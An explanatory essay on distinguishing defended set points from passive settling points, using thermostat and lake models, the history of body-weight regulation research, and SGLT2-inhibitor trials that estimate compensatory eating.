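# How to tell a defended set point from an equilibrium that depends on the environment

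## What is the difference between a defended set point and a settling point?

The temperature of a heated house, the depth of a lake and the weight of an adult can all stay near one level for long periods. A defended set point is a level that some mechanism acts to restore whenever the quantity drifts away from it. A settling point is the level at which gains and losses happen to cancel, without any such mechanism. The two can look identical from outside, so telling them apart takes experiments. Control engineers can describe both mathematically, but physiologists have argued since the 1970s over which one describes body weight. The same question now arises for artificial agents that learn by trial and error to keep a resource, such as an energy store, from running out.

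A thermostat is the usual example of a defended set point. The householder chooses a temperature. When the weather turns cold, the house loses heat faster, a sensor detects the drop in temperature, and the boiler burns more fuel until heat supply matches heat loss again, with the room still close to the chosen temperature.

*Set points, settling points and some alternative models* (Speakman, Levitsky and colleagues, 2011) illustrates a settling point with a lake. Rain in the hills feeds the lake, and water leaves through an outlet, faster when the water there is deeper. The lake rises in a wet year and falls in a dry one until outflow again equals inflow. If the daily outflow is *k* times the depth and rain brings in an amount *R* each day, the depth settles at *R*/*k*, so twice the rain gives twice the depth. The lake has no target depth and no mechanism for correcting departures from one.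 Speakman and colleagues point out that such a system requires only that one flow be independent of the level and another rise and fall with it.

### The terms

The *regulated variable* is the quantity whose level is in question, such as room temperature, the depth of a lake, or body fat. Physiologists often use the term more strictly. *A physiologist's view of homeostasis* (Modell, Cliff and colleagues, 2015) reserves it for a variable that the body has a sensor for, such as blood pressure. Heart rate does not qualify, because the body changes it to keep blood pressure steady but has no sensor for it. The looser sense is more useful here because it lets us ask whether a lake's depth is defended before we know the answer.

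*Effort* is what the system does to move the variable. A boiler burns fuel, an animal eats or shivers, and a car's cruise control opens the throttle. *Gain* is how much the effort changes for each unit the variable is off target. If two cars on cruise control climb the same hill, the one whose throttle opens further for each kilometre per hour lost has the higher gain, and it slows down less.

A *push* is a disturbance of the variable itself, such as leaving the front door open for ten minutes or overeating throughout a holiday. A push can also last much longer, as when the door stays open all day. An *environmental parameter* is a lasting property of the surroundings that determines how the variable increases or decreases, such as the thickness of the walls, the rainfall, the width of the lake's outlet, or the kind of food sold nearby.

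A system's response to a disturbance has a passive part and an active part, and nearly every experiment on the subject depends on separating them. *Passive compensation* is the change in gains or losses that follows from the new level itself. A house that has cooled loses heat more slowly because the gap between indoor and outdoor temperatures has narrowed, and this would happen even without a boiler. *Active compensation* is a change in effort beyond what the new level produces by itself, such as the boiler burning more fuel. *Body weight regulation models in humans* (Fernández-Verdejo, Ravussin and Galgani, 2025) makes the same distinction for body weight. A heavier body burns more energy because there is more of it, which is passive compensation. But people may also compensate actively, by eating more after a period of forced underfeeding than they did before it, or by burning less energy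 after weight loss than the missing tissue can explain.

A *defended set point* is a level to which a system returns the regulated variable by changing its own effort. This definition describes the system's behaviour without specifying a mechanism, which is useful because the mechanism is often unknown. In an engineered system such as cruise control, the set point is easy to find because the driver entered it. For most bodily variables, Modell and colleagues concede, nobody knows which cells or molecules generate the corresponding signal, and physiologists can say only that the body behaves as though there were one.

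### Where the contrast came from

The argument about body weight began with studies of rats. Gordon Kennedy reported in *The role of depot fat in the hypothalamic control of food intake* (1953) that a young rat matches its eating to its energy needs so precisely that its fat stores stay almost constant. It eats more when it loses more heat or produces milk, and its weight barely changes. Damage to the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, led to overeating and obesity.

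*Gordon C. Kennedy and the Lipostatic Control of Eating* (Levitsky, 2016) describes the experiments, some of which used only a handful of animals. John Brobeck had proposed a leading theory at the time, that temperature receptors in the brain stimulated eating in the cold and inhibited it in the warm. If the brain damage had destroyed those receptors, a heated room should no longer have reduced the rats' appetite, but it reduced their appetite as much as that of intact rats. Kennedy then underfed the obese animals until they returned to their pre-surgery weight. When he gave them free access to food, they overate again. In another trial, with two damaged rats and one healthy littermate, he mixed the feed half and half with kaolin, a clay. The damaged rats ate less and lost weight, while the healthy one was hardly affected. Back on ordinary feed, the damaged rats doubled their intake and regained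 the weight they had reached after the operation.

Kennedy proposed that fat tissue gives off a signal, that the brain compares this signal with a target, and that any mismatch changes eating or energy use until fat returns to the target level. Kennedy called this process lipostasis. Richard Keesey and Terry Powley applied the phrase "set point" to Kennedy's idea in 1975. In 1994, researchers discovered a plausible signal, leptin, a hormone that fat cells release in proportion to the amount of fat.

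Two replies appeared in 1977. Payne and Dugdale built a mathematical model in which any mismatch between food and energy needs changes body weight, and the changed weight alters the needs until the mismatch is gone. This model works like the lake, with food as the rain. David Wirtshafter and Jack Davis proposed a different model, which they called a "settling point". Geary (2018), in *Jack Davis and David Wirtshafter on Settling Points and Parsimony*, supplies the equations they left out. The attraction of the food stimulates eating with strength *s*, and a feedback signal that grows with body weight at rate *h* inhibits it. Weight stops changing when the two cancel, at *s*/*h*. Tastier food raises *s* and makes the animal heavier, while doubling *h* halves the weight change that a given food produces.

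Nothing in this model stores a target. Geary distinguishes a set point, which is an input to the system, from a settling point, which is an output. Wirtshafter and Davis preferred the model without a target because it was simpler and could still account for the data of the time, including some that the set-point model explained poorly. For example, rats with the hypothalamic damage that Kennedy studied are finicky, and on unpalatable food they weigh no more than healthy rats. A lower *s* explains this, but a fixed target, even a raised one, does not. Wirtshafter and Davis added that a set point for weight would have to be something in the brain, and that only its discovery would justify the hypothesis. According to Geary, nobody had found it forty years later.

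### Two senses of "settling point"

The lake's level stabilizes at *R*/*k*, and the weight of the rat in Wirtshafter and Davis's model stabilizes at *s*/*h*. The formulas have the same form, but in the lake, and in Payne and Dugdale's model, the level affects only what drains away. In Wirtshafter and Davis's model, the rat's weight affects how much it eats, and so how much effort it makes.

Both meanings of "settling point" are still in use. Speakman and colleagues use the term for the passive balance, as do Müller, Geisler and colleagues (2018). Their paper, *Recent advances in understanding body weight homeostasis in humans*, describes it as a new steady weight that requires no feedback control of eating or energy use. Geary counts Speakman and colleagues among those who have misunderstood the original idea. Fernández-Verdejo and colleagues call the passive case "dynamic equilibrium" and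 use "settling point" for an active response weaker than a set point implies, so that weight settles between the old level and the level that passive balance alone would give. Speakman and Hall (2023) also use the term "dynamic equilibrium", and treat it and the set point as the two ends of a continuum of feedback gain.

From here on, *settling point* means only a passive balance, like the lake's. It excludes weak active regulation, even where an author calls that a settling point. Wirtshafter and Davis's model therefore describes a defended level, because eating changes in response to weight, even though the model contains no stored target. Whether a defended level needs a stored target is a separate question.

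Speakman and Hall's continuum shows that the line between a defended set point and a settling point is less sharp than two separate categories suggest. If a boiler burns only slightly more fuel for each degree a room cools, the room's temperature is, for practical purposes, a settling point. An experiment can estimate how much active compensation there is, which may be only a little.

### Why a return after a push is not enough

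Steadiness by itself is poor evidence of regulation. *Revisiting concepts of thermal physiology* (Mitchell, Fuller and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an Antarctic icefish whose core temperature varies less than that of large mammals because it lives in sea water of constant temperature. Steady body weight is poor evidence too. Speakman and colleagues calculate that an average western European man of 45 takes in only about 0.27% more energy over a year than he expends. If a heavier body burns more energy, intake and expenditure will drift into near agreement without the finely tuned control system that people often infer.

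A system can return to its old level after a push without defending a set point, although this return is the sign people most often rely on. A ball in a bowl has no target, but it rolls back to the bottom after a push in any direction, unless the push sends it over the rim. The ball therefore shows both of the behavioural signs that philosophers had proposed for goal-directed systems: persistence, meaning that the system adjusts to whatever threatens to carry it away from the goal state, and plasticity, meaning that it can reach that state by different routes and from different starting points. The philosopher Bedau calls this the equilibrium problem in *Goal-directed systems and the good*.

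Bedau tries a series of repairs, several based on the work of Ernest Nagel, and finds a counterexample to each. Requiring at least two independent variables to govern the system excludes the ball in the bowl but admits a pendulum on a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature. Requiring two independent restoring forces still admits a pendulum with a steel bob above a magnet. Nagel later proposed that the balance must come from the way the system is put together, as with a steam engine, where nothing corrects the speed once the governor is disconnected. Bedau answers that the ball's balance also depends on how its system is put together, since shattering the bowl would end it. Bedau concludes that no purely descriptive, value-free account will separate goal-directed systems from the rest.

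To tell a defended set point from a settling point, one needs a kind of effort that can be measured separately from the level, but not a theory of goals. The ball makes no such effort. The energy that carries it back came from the flick, whereas a boiler burns fuel that the open door did not supply. The force on the ball grows as it climbs the side of the bowl, but on the definitions above this is passive compensation, because it follows entirely from where the ball is and how the bowl curves. Someone might still call this force effort, which shows a limitation of the method. The experimenter has to decide in advance what counts as effort, and a bad choice can give the wrong answer.

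A settling point is easier to mistake for a defended set point when the variable is body weight. Speakman and colleagues imagine a 70 kg person who eats and expends 12 megajoules a day, then cuts intake to 9. The person loses weight, and because a smaller body needs less energy, expenditure falls too. The loss stops when expenditure reaches 9. When the person goes back to eating 12, weight rises until expenditure is 12 again, at which point the body has regained its old composition. Someone who tracked only the person's weight could easily conclude that the body had defended it. Yet intake never rose above 12, and expenditure never fell below what a body of that size would explain. Active compensation would have changed one of the two, and the weight would have come back faster.

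Nor does a defended variable always return in full while the disturbance lasts. When heat or cold challenges a mammal, Mitchell and colleagues write, its responses bring heat gain and heat loss back into balance, and its temperature may steady somewhat above or below where it started. So a return can occur without any defence, and defence can occur without a full return. Five kinds of experiment get further:

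- Measure the effort. Push the variable off its level and see whether fuel, food or work changes by more than the new level explains.
- Change the environment. Alter the insulation, the rainfall or the food supply for good, and see whether it is mainly the level that shifts or mainly the effort.
- Move the target. Where a set point can change, see whether effort starts driving the variable towards the new level.
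- Vary the size and direction of the push. Some systems respond only outside a certain range, or more strongly on one side than the other.
- Alter what the system senses. Warm the thermostat's sensor, leave the room alone, and see whether the boiler cuts back.

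## Why can the resting level alone not tell them apart?

Two neighbouring rooms stay at 18°C all month. One has a stove that burns at a constant rate, and the other has a heater with a thermostat. Their temperature records are the same, so nobody could tell from them which room has the thermostat. Even disturbing the rooms and watching them recover may not reveal which one it is.

### Two rooms at 18 degrees

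Let *x* be the temperature of a room and *T* the temperature outside. The room loses heat in proportion to the difference between the two, and a heater adds heat at a rate *u*:

d*x*/d*t* = *a*(*T* − *x*) + *u*

The left-hand side is the rate at which the room's temperature changes, in degrees per hour. The *leak rate*, *a*, measures how easily heat escapes. If *a* is 1, an unheated room one degree warmer than the air outside starts to cool at one degree per hour. Thicker walls would make *a* smaller. Both *a* and *T* are environmental parameters. The heating, *u*, is the effort, measured as how fast it would warm a room with no leak, in degrees per hour.

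The temperature stops changing when the right-hand side equals zero. With a stove that burns at a constant rate, this happens at

*x* = *T* + *u*/*a*

which is the formula for the lake again, with the stove as the rain and the leak as the outlet.

The simplest kind of thermostat heats in proportion to the shortfall, so that *u* = *k*(*r* − *x*). Here *r* is the temperature on the dial and *k* is the gain. Putting this into the first equation gives a resting temperature of

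*x* = (*aT* + *kr*)/(*a* + *k*)

This is a weighted average of the outdoor temperature and the dial setting, with the leak rate and the gain as the weights. On a cold day the room therefore rests somewhat below the dial setting. It has to, because this heater produces heat only while there is a shortfall. (A regulator with integral control, whose effort keeps rising for as long as any shortfall remains, would close the gap.)

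When *a* = 1, *k* = 9, the dial is set to 20 and the outdoor temperature is 0, the thermostat room rests at 180/10 = 18 degrees. That is two degrees below the dial setting, so its heater supplies 9 × 2 = 18 units of heat. If the constant stove also supplies 18 units, its room rests at 18 degrees too.

The two rooms now have the same temperature and the same effort. The effort is equal because a room with a leak rate of 1 that is 18 degrees warmer than the air outside loses 18 degrees' worth of heat per hour, and whatever keeps it at that temperature has to replace exactly that much. We therefore can't distinguish the rooms by their temperature or by their fuel bills from a month without disturbances.

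The two rooms respond differently when the outdoor temperature drops to −10. The stove still supplies 18, so its room falls to 8. The thermostat room falls only to 17, because its heater now supplies 27. The rooms also differ if the outdoor temperature stays at 0 but someone removes enough insulation to double the leak rate. The stove room then falls to 9, while the thermostat room falls to about 16.4 and its heater supplies almost 33.

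### A draughty room with no heater

Someone who cannot change the weather might try a push. Open the windows until both rooms have cooled to 13, close them again, and time the recovery. With the original numbers, the stove room follows d*x*/d*t* = 18 − *x*, and the gap between its temperature and 18 halves about every 42 minutes. The thermostat room follows

d*x*/d*t* = 180 − 10*x*

and its gap halves about every four minutes. Such a quick recovery looks like good evidence of a thermostat, and it would be, if the observer knew how leaky the room was.

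But 180 − 10*x* equals 10(18 − *x*), which also describes an unheated room with a leak rate of 10 and surroundings at 18, like a shed with its doors open on a mild day. The shed rests at the same temperature as the thermostat room, and after the same disturbance it returns to that temperature along the same curve.

The temperature of a room with a proportional thermostat depends on four quantities: the leak rate *a*, the outdoor temperature *T*, the gain *k* and the dial setting *r*. In unchanging conditions, the room behaves like an unheated one with a leak rate of *a* + *k* and surroundings at (*aT* + *kr*)/(*a* + *k*). A temperature record taken in those conditions gives only the resting level and the speed of return, so even a longer record or a better thermometer would not determine all four quantities.

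The small temperature fluctuations that draughts and visitors cause don't distinguish the two rooms either. If random disturbances of the same strength affect both rooms, their temperatures vary equally. With a continuous random disturbance of variance σ² per hour, the variance of the temperature is σ²/(2(*a* + *k*)), which again depends on the leak rate *a* and the gain *k* only through their sum.

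To tell the twins apart, the observer needs more than the temperature. One option is to measure the effort. The thermostat room's heater supplies 63 when the room is at 13, whereas the shed has no heater. Another is to disable the heater, after which the thermostat room cools to 0. The observer can also change the environment. If the surroundings of both become 10 degrees colder, the thermostat room settles at 17 and the shed at 8.

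But the result depends on which environmental parameter is changed. Doubling the leak rate of both would cool the thermostat room to 16.4 and leave the shed at exactly 18, because a room at the temperature of its surroundings loses no net heat to them, however thin its walls are. Anyone who ran only this test would wrongly conclude that the shed was better regulated.

Marken, in *The Study of Living Control Systems*, retells a similar case that William James described in 1890. When nothing is in the way, iron filings move towards a magnet as reliably as Romeo moves towards Juliet. A card stops the filings, but Romeo finds a way past a wall.

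Models of body weight can be just as hard to tell apart. Chow and Hall (2008), in *The dynamics of human body weight change*, compared two kinds of model that divide the body into fat and lean tissue. In the first kind, a given diet leads to a single combination of fat and lean tissue. In the second, the same diet is compatible with infinitely many combinations, and where a person ends up depends on where they started. When Chow and Hall cut the simulated diet from 12 megajoules a day to 10, both models produced identical weight-loss curves. They showed that for every model of the second kind, there is one of the first kind that responds identically to any change in intake, so experiments that only alter how much people eat cannot distinguish them.

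A different disturbance could tell the two models apart. Chow and Hall repeated the simulated diet but removed 10 kg of fat on day 100, as liposuction might. In the first model, weight eventually reached the same level as without the surgery, while in the second it settled permanently at a different level. The closest human experiment they found was a study of forty men with growth hormone deficiency. Eighteen months of hormone treatment changed the men's body composition, but 18 months after treatment ended it had almost returned to its original state, apart from about 2% more lean tissue. Chow and Hall thought this gave some support to the first kind of model but did not settle the matter.

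Even a clear return of fat after surgery would not have shown active defence. In both models, the fat comes back even though food intake is held constant and energy expenditure depends only on the diet and the state of the body.

### Defence comes in degrees

The stove room and the thermostat room suggest a way to measure how strongly a system defends its level. When the outdoor temperature falls by 10 degrees, the stove room falls by 10. The thermostat room falls by only 10 × *a*/(*a* + *k*), which is 1 degree. The thermostat has cancelled the remaining fraction of the change:

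*k*/(*a* + *k*)

With a leak rate of 1 and a gain of 9, this comes to 90%. It is zero for a constant stove and approaches 100% as the gain grows.

The rooms in the following table all have a leak rate of 1. When the outdoor temperature is 0, each rests at 18 and receives heat at a rate of 18. The last two columns show what happens when the outdoor temperature falls to −10.

| Gain *k* | Dial setting *r* | Share of the change cancelled | New level | New effort |
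|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant stove) | none | 0% | 8 | 18 |
| 0.1 | 198 | 9% | 8.9 | 18.9 |
| 1 | 36 | 50% | 13 | 23 |
| 9 | 20 | 90% | 17 | 27 |
| 99 | 18.2 | 99% | 17.9 | 27.9 |

Before the cold spell, these rooms are indistinguishable. The resting level is not even a rough guide to the target, since a room at 18 might have its dial at 18.2, at 36 or even at 198, though that last setting would be unrealistic for a house.

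The heater in the second row, with a gain of 0.1 and a dial setting of 198, is a thermostat by construction and does respond to cold, but it behaves almost exactly like the stove. If the gain were lowered further and the dial raised to keep the room resting at 18, the heater would become a constant stove in the limit. This is a numerical example of Speakman and Hall's continuum. An experiment that finds no active compensation therefore only puts an upper limit on how strong that compensation could be. Detecting the weak thermostat in the table would require noticing a 5% rise in fuel use.

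The measure also depends on the surroundings. The thermostat that cancels 90% of a change in a room with a leak rate of 1 cancels only 82% after the leak rate doubles, because *k*/(*a* + *k*) is then 9/11. This matches the earlier example, in which the stove room cooled by 9 degrees after losing insulation and the thermostat room cooled by about 1.6, which is 18% as much. Describing a heater as 90% effective would therefore be misleading without saying which house it is in.

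Control engineers often use a closely related quantity, the *loop gain*, which for this room is *k*/*a*. Marken describes it as a measure of the "strength" of a control system. A system with a loop gain of 9 cancels 90% of a change, and one with a loop gain of 1 cancels half. Marken's simplified equations for a properly working control system treat the sensed variable as approximately equal to its target. This approximation is good when the loop gain is high but poor for weak regulators, which may rest far from their targets. Where real people fall on this scale has to be measured, and it can't be determined from their weight on an ordinary day.

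### What steady body weight can show

Many people have nevertheless taken steady weight, together with the close yearly match between intake and expenditure, as proof that the body controls eating precisely. In *The Rise and Fall of Physiological Theories*, Levitsky, Barre and colleagues (2022) reject this argument, even though they estimate the average American's yearly surplus at less than 1% of intake.

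A steady weight already implies a close match between the energy people absorb and the energy they use, because any surplus stays in the body as tissue. The small percentage therefore restates the steady weight in different units, and is less remarkable than it sounds. In the stove room, heat supplied and heat lost match perfectly, though nothing there controls either.

A yearly total can also hide variation within the year. Speakman and colleagues point out that weight may hold steady for long stretches and rise during short bouts of overeating, such as the American holiday season between Thanksgiving and New Year. Outside those bouts, daily intake might match expenditure more closely than the annual figure suggests. If the body balances the two over weeks, though, the match on any single day might be very poor.

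Levitsky and colleagues offer a model to explain why weight does not drift further, similar to one that Westerterp and colleagues had simulated in 1995. They assume that daily intake and daily expenditure each vary at random around an average, and that expenditure rises and falls in proportion to body weight. Under these assumptions, weight stays roughly constant with no feedback from weight to eating.

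The mechanism is the leak in the stove room. For small changes in weight, Chow and Hall reduce their equations to

*ρ* d*M*/d*t* = *μ* − *ε*(*M* − *M*₀)

where *M* is body weight and *M*₀ a reference weight. The energy content of a kilogram of weight change is *ρ*, the extra energy that each additional kilogram burns per day is *ε*, and *μ* is the daily surplus that the person's diet would produce at the reference weight. Food takes the place of the stove, and the leak rate is *ε*/*ρ*.

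This leak is slow. According to *Quantification of the effect of energy imbalance on bodyweight* (2011), the body needs about a year to cover half the distance to its new weight after a lasting change in intake. But even a slow leak greatly limits random variation in weight. Suppose that a person's energy balance is off by 3 megajoules on a typical day, a quarter of a 12-megajoule diet, and that each day's error is independent of the last. Chow and Hall's figures imply that each kilogram of weight change corresponds to about 29 megajoules in somebody carrying 20 kg of fat. With a half-time of one year, the person's weight would then vary with a standard deviation of about 1.7 kg, no matter how long it was tracked. Without the leak, the errors would accumulate, and the standard deviation would pass 6 kg within ten years.

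More careful versions of this calculation give the same result. *The behaviour of a neutral model of weight* examines how much regulation a body needs beyond the feedback that its own mass provides. Using published estimates of the energy needed to gain weight, the effect of weight on resting metabolism and the daily variation in eating and activity, it finds that weight will fluctuate only slightly. Fernández-Verdejo and colleagues note that most adults' weight fluctuates by less than 5%, and that feedback on intake or expenditure is not needed to explain this. In *Short and long-term energy intake patterns and their implications*, Chow and Hall conclude that stable weight does not require active control of eating over short periods. They call the evidence for control over long periods equivocal and want better ways to measure long-term changes in what people eat.

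The weak point of these models is their assumption that daily intake varies around a fixed average. If that average shifts, the extra energy a heavier body burns does little to limit the change in weight. On Chow and Hall's figures, a kilogram of added weight that is one-third lean tissue burns about 0.08 megajoules a day, so a person who permanently ate one extra megajoule a day would gain roughly 12 kg before expenditure caught up. Long-term stability therefore requires something to keep average intake fairly steady. Habit or a constant food supply might do it, and so might an appetite that responds to body fat. The models defeat the argument from precision by showing that weight can stay steady without active regulation, but they do not show that people lack such regulation.

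Larger data sets do not remove the ambiguity. *The statistical mechanics of human weight change* (Lang, De Sterck and Abrams, 2017) compiled what was then the largest collection of year-to-year changes in body mass index (BMI, weight divided by height squared). On average, heavy people became lighter from one year to the next and light people became heavier, while individual values fluctuated by an amount proportional to BMI. The paper explains the distribution of BMI in the population as a balance between these random fluctuations and a drift towards a "natural set point".

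The drift is real, but a passive leak would also produce one. If people also ate less as they grew heavier, this would add to the leak's effect, as the thermostat's gain does in the warm room, and the records would show a faster drift towards some resting weight. BMI records contain only the combined rate. To work out how much of it comes from appetite, we would have to measure how much people eat when their weight is away from its usual level.

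## Does the system work harder when it is pushed?

An experimenter can estimate how hard a system works even when the work can't be recorded directly, such as everything that several hundred people eat in a year. The experimenter applies a push of known size, calculates how far the variable would move if the system responded only passively, and measures how far it actually moves. If it moves less than calculated, active compensation accounts for the difference.

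Suppose that somebody hides a cooling unit in each of the two rooms from the previous section, and that each unit removes 9 units of heat an hour. The stove room, with its leak rate of 1, falls by 9 degrees. The thermostat room falls by only 0.9, because its heater goes from 18 units to 26.1. A constant drain *d* lowers the level by *d*/(*a* + *k*), so an observer who knows the drain and the leak rate can work out the gain from the fall in temperature:

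*k* = *d*/fall − *a*

This gives 9/0.9 − 1 = 9 for the thermostat room and 9/9 − 1 = 0 for the stove room. The calculation requires the correct leak rate. The draughty shed would also cool by 0.9 degrees, so someone who assumed a leak rate of 1 would wrongly conclude that it had a thermostat.

The push should last long enough to reveal where a slow system is heading. If the system is a person, they should also be unaware of the push. Dieters know they are short of energy and resist their appetite, so what they eat reflects their resolve as well as their hunger.

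### A loss of energy that patients cannot feel

SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of diabetes drugs, provide such a push. The kidneys filter glucose out of the blood and then take nearly all of it back, largely through a transporter protein called SGLT2. The drugs block this protein, so patients lose some glucose, and the energy it contains, in their urine every day. Nobody asks them to eat less, and they have no direct way of knowing how much energy they are losing.

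Polidori, Sanghvi and colleagues (2016), in *How Strongly Does Appetite Counter Weight Loss?*, analysed a 52-week placebo-controlled trial of one of these drugs, canagliflozin. The 153 treated patients lost roughly 360 kcal a day in their urine. Polidori and colleagues had no record of the patients' meals, so they used a mathematical model of human metabolism to calculate intake from the patients' weight changes and the calories lost in urine. Intake rose by about 100 kcal a day for each kilogram lost, more than three times the accompanying fall in energy expenditure. *Weight Loss Leads to Strong Increase in Appetite*, a summary by the US research institute NIDDK, adds that the same calculation found no such rise in the 89 patients on placebo.

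A rough calculation shows how much difference this makes. Take the passive fall in expenditure as 30 kcal a day per kilogram, and the extra eating as 100. Weight stops falling when the two together cancel the drain:

360/(30 + 100) ≈ 2.8 kg

If only expenditure responded, the loss would reach 360/30 = 12 kg. On these figures, appetite cancels about 77% of the weight loss the drug would otherwise cause.

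But a passive body would need years to lose the full 12 kg, so it would be unfair to compare that figure with the patients' weight at week 52. After *t* days, the expected loss is

*d*/(*ε* + *k*) × (1 − e^(−(*ε* + *k*)*t*/*ρ*))

where *ε* is the 30 kcal of passive change, *k* is the gain of 100 kcal, and *ρ* is the energy content of a kilogram of lost weight, here taken as 8,000 kcal.

| Time on the drug | Loss with passive compensation only | Loss with appetite feedback as well |
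|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks | 3.2 kg | 2.1 kg |
| 26 weeks | 5.9 kg | 2.6 kg |
| 52 weeks | 8.9 kg | 2.8 kg |
| Eventually | 12 kg | 2.8 kg |

The passive body in this table reaches half its final weight loss in about six months, faster than the year quoted earlier, because 30 kcal is at the high end of the estimates. The two columns are still far apart after a year. With appetite feedback, the loss is nearly complete at 26 weeks, which agrees with NIDDK's description of a slowdown after about six months.

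The patients actually lost about eight pounds, or 3.6 kg, which gives a gain of 360/3.6 − 30 = 70, less than 100. But some of the lost weight was probably water, because these drugs also increase urination. If one kilogram was water, the gain is 108. Polidori and colleagues used the whole course of the weight loss, which is better than relying on a single endpoint, but the example shows how sensitive such estimates are to small errors in weight.

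The method has a more basic limitation. The model attributes any energy it cannot otherwise account for to eating. If patients moved less, or if their energy loss shrank as treatment lowered their blood glucose, the model would count the difference as extra food.

The plateau itself is nevertheless hard to explain passively. The patients were still losing glucose when their weight levelled off. If the drain was still 360 kcal a day, a body 3.6 kg lighter would have made up only about 110 of it by burning less. The other 250 had to come from extra food or from a fall in expenditure beyond what the smaller body explains. Either would be active compensation. (Expenditure can respond actively too, as experiments with 10% weight gain or loss suggest.)

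Ferrannini, Hach and colleagues (2015), in *Energy Balance After Sodium-Glucose Cotransporter 2 Inhibition*, allowed for the decline in urinary calorie loss by estimating that loss repeatedly from each patient's kidney function and blood glucose. They followed 86 patients who took a related drug, empagliflozin, for 90 weeks. The patients lost about 206 kcal a day in their urine and should have lost 11.3 kg if their eating had not changed, but they lost 3.2 kg. In the model, a 13% rise in intake, or 269 kcal a day, accounted for the difference.

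Dividing 269 by 3.2 gives 84 kcal a day per kilogram, close to the canagliflozin result. However, the published figures are not fully consistent. According to the model, a loss of 3.2 kg corresponds to a lasting deficit of 51 kcal a day, so about 155 kcal of extra food would have offset the rest of the drain. That would make the gain only about 48. A 2% rise in expenditure from digesting the extra food explains some of the discrepancy, and medians of different quantities need not add up. It seems safest to put the gain in this study between 50 and 85. Patients lost an average of 29% of the predicted weight, but individuals varied widely, with a standard deviation of 41 percentage points.

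Hall and Sanghvi worked on both analyses and used the same kind of model, so the agreement between the two drugs does little to test the model itself. Animal experiments are a better check because researchers can weigh and ration an animal's food, without needing a model of metabolism. Rationing the food is equivalent to disabling the heater. Obese rats on another SGLT2 inhibitor, dapagliflozin, ate 30% more and lost about 4% of their weight. When researchers gave treated rats only as much food as untreated rats ate, the loss was about 13%, so extra eating had cancelled roughly two thirds of the effect. The review *Exploring the disconnect* reports that mice on canagliflozin ate about 40% more and lost no weight, but lost weight when their food was fixed.

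### When measured meals show no change

The most direct test in people found no sign that the body compensates for weight loss. Rajeev, Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence of compensatory changes in energy balance*, gave patients with type 2 diabetes dapagliflozin and placebo in random order, for 12 weeks each and also for one week each, without telling them which they were taking. On test days, the patients ate a fixed breakfast and then, at lunch, as much pasta in tomato sauce as they wanted. After 12 weeks, they had lost 2.84 kg on the drug and 0.87 kg on placebo, but they ate nearly the same amount of pasta (433 g and 428 g). Hunger ratings, resting energy expenditure and the brain's responses to pictures of food did not differ either.

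This seems to contradict the modelling, and Rajeev and colleagues interpret it that way. They note that the modelling studies were retrospective and relied on a series of assumptions, whereas their own trial measured what people ate.

The trial was too imprecise to distinguish a gain of zero from a gain of 100 or 300 kcal a day per kilogram lost. Patients on dapagliflozin had lost about 2 kg more than those on placebo, so a gain of 100 would have made them eat about 200 kcal more a day, or a tenth of a 2,000 kcal diet. If they spread the increase evenly over their meals, it would have added about 43 g of pasta, and a gain of 300 would have added about 129 g. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 128 g less to 139 g more, which includes both of these increases and no increase at all.

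The trial was less precise than planned. In their protocol, *Compensatory changes in energy balance during dapagliflozin treatment in type 2 diabetes* (2017), Rajeev, Sprung and colleagues expected patients to eat 240 to 260 kcal more a day, and chose a sample size meant to detect an increase of 57.5 g in the test meal. The actual standard error was 67 g, more than three times what their plan allowed. With a standard error that large, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 190 g, or 44% of the meal.

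The hunger ratings are stronger evidence because they were more precise. After 12 weeks, average hunger over the day was 30.6 out of 100 on the drug and 32.2 on placebo, and the confidence interval excluded a rise of more than 1.7 points. But people who have been eating a little more at home to make up for the loss may not feel hungrier, and nobody knows how many points on a hunger scale correspond to an extra 200 kcal.

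Rajeev and colleagues suggest that the body might have conserved energy instead, reasoning that expenditure should have fallen along with weight but did not. This seems to count against their suggestion, because if expenditure does not fall, the deficit stays larger and the missing weight loss is harder to explain. They also measured expenditure in 20-minute sessions while patients lay under a ventilated hood, which would have missed any reduction in movement. An earlier study, *Metabolic response to sodium-glucose cotransporter 2 inhibition in type 2 diabetic patients* (Ferrannini, Muscelli and colleagues, 2014), likewise found no change in expenditure at rest or after meals on empagliflozin. Eating is therefore the likelier explanation, unless patients became less active.

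The length of the trial also matters. In the table above, the passive and regulated bodies differ by only about one kilogram after 12 weeks of treatment, but by six kilograms after a year. Both the weights and the single meals in a 12-week trial are poorly suited to measuring a feedback that grows with the weight lost.

Sargeant, King and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of empagliflozin, dietary energy restriction, or both*, looked for a hormonal cause. They assigned 68 adults to placebo, a diet, empagliflozin, or both the diet and the drug for 24 weeks. They set the diet to remove about as much energy as the drug, roughly 360 kcal a day. Those on the drug alone lost only 2.2 kg, whereas the passive calculation predicts 5 to 6 kg, so something opposed the weight loss. But three gut hormones that affect appetite (peptide YY, GLP-1 and ghrelin) showed no consistent differences after a test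 meal, and neither did the participants' reported appetite.

Gut hormones may be a poor guide to how much people eat. In *Discordance between gut-derived appetite hormones and energy intake in humans*, Hengist, Sciarrillo and colleagues studied 20 adults living on a research ward and found that the two did not go together. Sargeant and colleagues conclude only that the hormones may not be what holds back weight loss on empagliflozin.

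Other studies of what patients eat on these drugs have had mixed results. A Japanese pilot study, *Changes in daily intake of nutrients and foods including confectionery*, cites a report of higher sugar intake after patients started dapagliflozin, along with several studies that found no difference in diet. In a recent review, *Central Responses to SGLT2 Inhibition* (2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues stress that inferring intake from a model differs from measuring it. They think compensatory eating may occur in some circumstances and at some stages of treatment, but do not consider it an established effect of the whole class of drugs.

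That caution is reasonable as far as eating goes, but the two methods detect different things. A weighed lunch can reveal a large change in how much food it takes to fill someone up, and it shows clearly that the change is in eating. It will easily miss an extra 100 kcal a day, about one slice of buttered bread. Over a year, that adds up to 36,500 kcal, or more than 4 kg of body weight at 8,000 kcal per kilogram. A weight curve shows that gain clearly, but not whether the person ate more or moved less.

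Hall (2023), in *Physiology of the Weight Loss Plateau*, provides a partial check on the inferred figures. In CALERIE, a two-year trial of calorie restriction, researchers had estimated intake from measured expenditure and changes in the body's energy stores. Hall's model fitted the participants' weight curve best when appetite rose by 82 kcal a day for each kilogram lost, and its simulated intake closely matched those estimates. However, the participants knew they were restricting calories, and Hall assumed that their effort to eat less stayed constant. If that effort faded over time, the 82 kcal figure would overstate the rise in appetite.

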